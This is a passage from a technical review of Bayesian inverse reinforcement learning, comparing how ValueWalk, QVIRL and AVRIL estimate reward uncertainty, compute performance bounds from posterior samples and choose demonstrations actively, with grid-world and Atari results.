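AVRIL's 90% intervals are far too narrow and miss 48% of the true rewards instead of 10%. QVIRL's intervals have almost exactly the right coverage, but coverage alone is a weak test. The experiment drew the true rewards from the prior, so the prior's own intervals would also cover 90% of them without using the demonstrations. The prior has a standard deviation of 3, which gives an average log density of −2.52, only slightly below ValueWalk's −2.43. Five short demonstrations visit at most 25 of the 64 states, so most rewards remain nearly as uncertain as they were under the prior.

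The policies show more clearly what each method learned. For each posterior, Bajgar and colleagues computed the policy with the highest average return and a cautious policy that maximises the average return over the worst tenth of reward functions (the conditional value at risk). They scored the policies under the true reward, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the optimal one.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return under ValueWalk's posterior | Worst-tenth return under ValueWalk's posterior |
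|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average-case | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average-case | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average-case | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's average-case policy scores about five points lower than ValueWalk's. Switching to QVIRL's cautious policy lowers average return by 17 points and raises return in the worst tenth by less than one point, which is well within the statistical error. ValueWalk's average-case policy does better in the worst tenth than QVIRL's cautious one. QVIRL therefore seems to represent the centre of the posterior well enough for planning, but not the combinations of rewards that make up its tail. The last two columns favour ValueWalk somewhat because they use its own posterior for scoring, although it also leads under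 the true reward.

### Performance bounds from the tail

The tail matters most when someone wants a guarantee before using a policy. Brown and Niekum, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute one from MCMC samples. For each sampled reward function, they calculate how much value the policy loses compared with the optimal policy for that reward. They sort the N losses and report the one in position

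k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2⌉,

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The result is an upper bound on the α-quantile of the loss, also called the value at risk.

With 495 retained samples, the 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 478th smallest loss. The bound on the 99th percentile is the 494th smallest, which is the second-worst loss. Any 95% confidence bound on the 99th percentile requires at least 299 independent samples, because with fewer there is more than a 5% chance that all of them fall below that percentile. An effective sample size of 50 is therefore too small for this bound, however many correlated samples the chain produced.

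On 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, the bound on the 95th-percentile loss after one demonstration was above the true loss in about 98% of trials and exceeded it by 0.94 on average. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which holds for any reward function, exceeded the true loss by 143 and would need 23,146 demonstrations to become as tight. In a driving simulation with a single safe demonstration, the sampled bounds ranked a safe policy first, followed by one that ignored other cars and then one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based only on how often each policy encountered each feature ranked the safe policy last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, whereas the safe policy preferred the right lane, and this difference raised the bound more than the other policies' collisions did.

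A MAP estimate can't replace MCMC samples for bounding a policy's loss. It keeps only one reward function, and its policy is optimal for that function, so the calculated loss is always zero. A fitted Gaussian can supply thousands of independent draws with almost no computation, but the bound is then only as accurate as the Gaussian's approximation of the posterior's tail.

Exact sampling doesn't protect against a wrong likelihood. Brown and Niekum found that when the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, bounds computed with β = 50 often fell below the true loss, while β values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds. At β = 50, the model treats the demonstrator's random actions as deliberate choices, and a longer chain would only approximate the wrong posterior more closely.

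### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner that can ask for help should ask where an answer would improve its policy. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduces ActiveVaR, which extends the performance bound to single states. ActiveVaR computes the current MAP policy's loss from each possible state under every posterior sample, then requests a demonstration in the state with the highest value at risk. It updates the posterior and repeats until the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit.

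This differs from asking about the states where the expert's action is most uncertain. In one grid, several states led unavoidably to a blue cell. The best action in those states was very uncertain, so an older method kept asking about them, even though the answers would hardly have changed the outcome. ActiveVaR instead asked about a yellow cell that the learner could avoid. On 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, it reduced policy loss faster than the older method.

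Brown and colleagues also tested a version in which a person marks the good and bad parts of a trajectory. In that version, a method based on information gain learned more from each question, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

These calculations need the joint distribution of the rewards, because the loss from a state depends on rewards all along the path. The loss can be small even if every reward is uncertain, for example when all the rewards might shift together. Separate error bars for each state don't show whether the rewards vary together.

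*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that chooses questions by how much information they are expected to provide about whether the learner's policy is close to optimal. Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the policy is probably within a chosen distance of the optimum, even when the expert makes mistakes.

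QVIRL did better as a basis for active learning than for cautious planning. On the random grids, a learner that used QVIRL to choose up to 30 starting states for the expert nearly matched one that used ValueWalk. With AVRIL, learning stalled after about ten questions. In a simulated spacecraft landing, two rules for choosing questions, one of them ActiveVaR, worked much better with QVIRL than asking at random. Choosing a question requires only a rough ranking of states by uncertainty, so it tolerates errors that would invalidate a numerical bound.

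### Where no reference exists

Replacing MCMC with a faster method loses a way to check the posterior's shape. MCMC doesn't assume a shape, so it can reveal when an approximation has the wrong one. AVRIL's published results looked good because they measured policies, and its overconfidence became obvious only when compared with MCMC samples. A single Gaussian also can't represent two separate peaks, such as those in the junction example, so a user who has only the Gaussian would not know that the second peak exists.

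QVIRL's advantage is that it can handle problems too large for MCMC over a full network. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on screen images from two Atari games, using 20 expert playthroughs of each. Unlike Bayesian REX, it needed neither frozen features nor rankings. The table compares it with IQ-Learn, which fits a single Q-function, and behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. The log-likelihood measures how well each method predicted the expert's actions in playthroughs it had not seen.

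| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL's scores are close to the best, and its predictions are far less overconfident. But good predictions of the expert's actions don't show that the posterior over rewards is right, because many rewards predict the same actions.

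Nobody has checked QVIRL's reward posterior on large problems. The comparison with ValueWalk covers grids with 64 states, and Bajgar, Abate, Gatsis and Osborne developed both methods. The version for large problems differs from the one tested on grids. It computes the KL term on batches of transitions and multiplies it by a coefficient the analyst must choose. A larger coefficient keeps the rewards closer to the prior, so the width of the posterior depends partly on this choice. Bajgar and colleagues list the absence of a parameter like AVRIL's λ among QVIRL's advantages, but this is true only of the grid version.

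On this evidence, QVIRL is accurate enough for average-case policies and for choosing questions, but performance bounds and cautious policies still need MCMC wherever it can run. Where it can't, the analyst can partly check the approximation by simulation. The analyst draws a reward function from the prior, plans for it once, simulates demonstrations and fits the approximate posterior to them. Repeating this 100 times shows whether 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time, to within roughly six percentage points. Intervals taken from the prior would also pass this test, so the analyst also has to check that the posterior's intervals are narrower. For performance bounds, the analyst should count how often the true loss exceeds the bound in the simulations.
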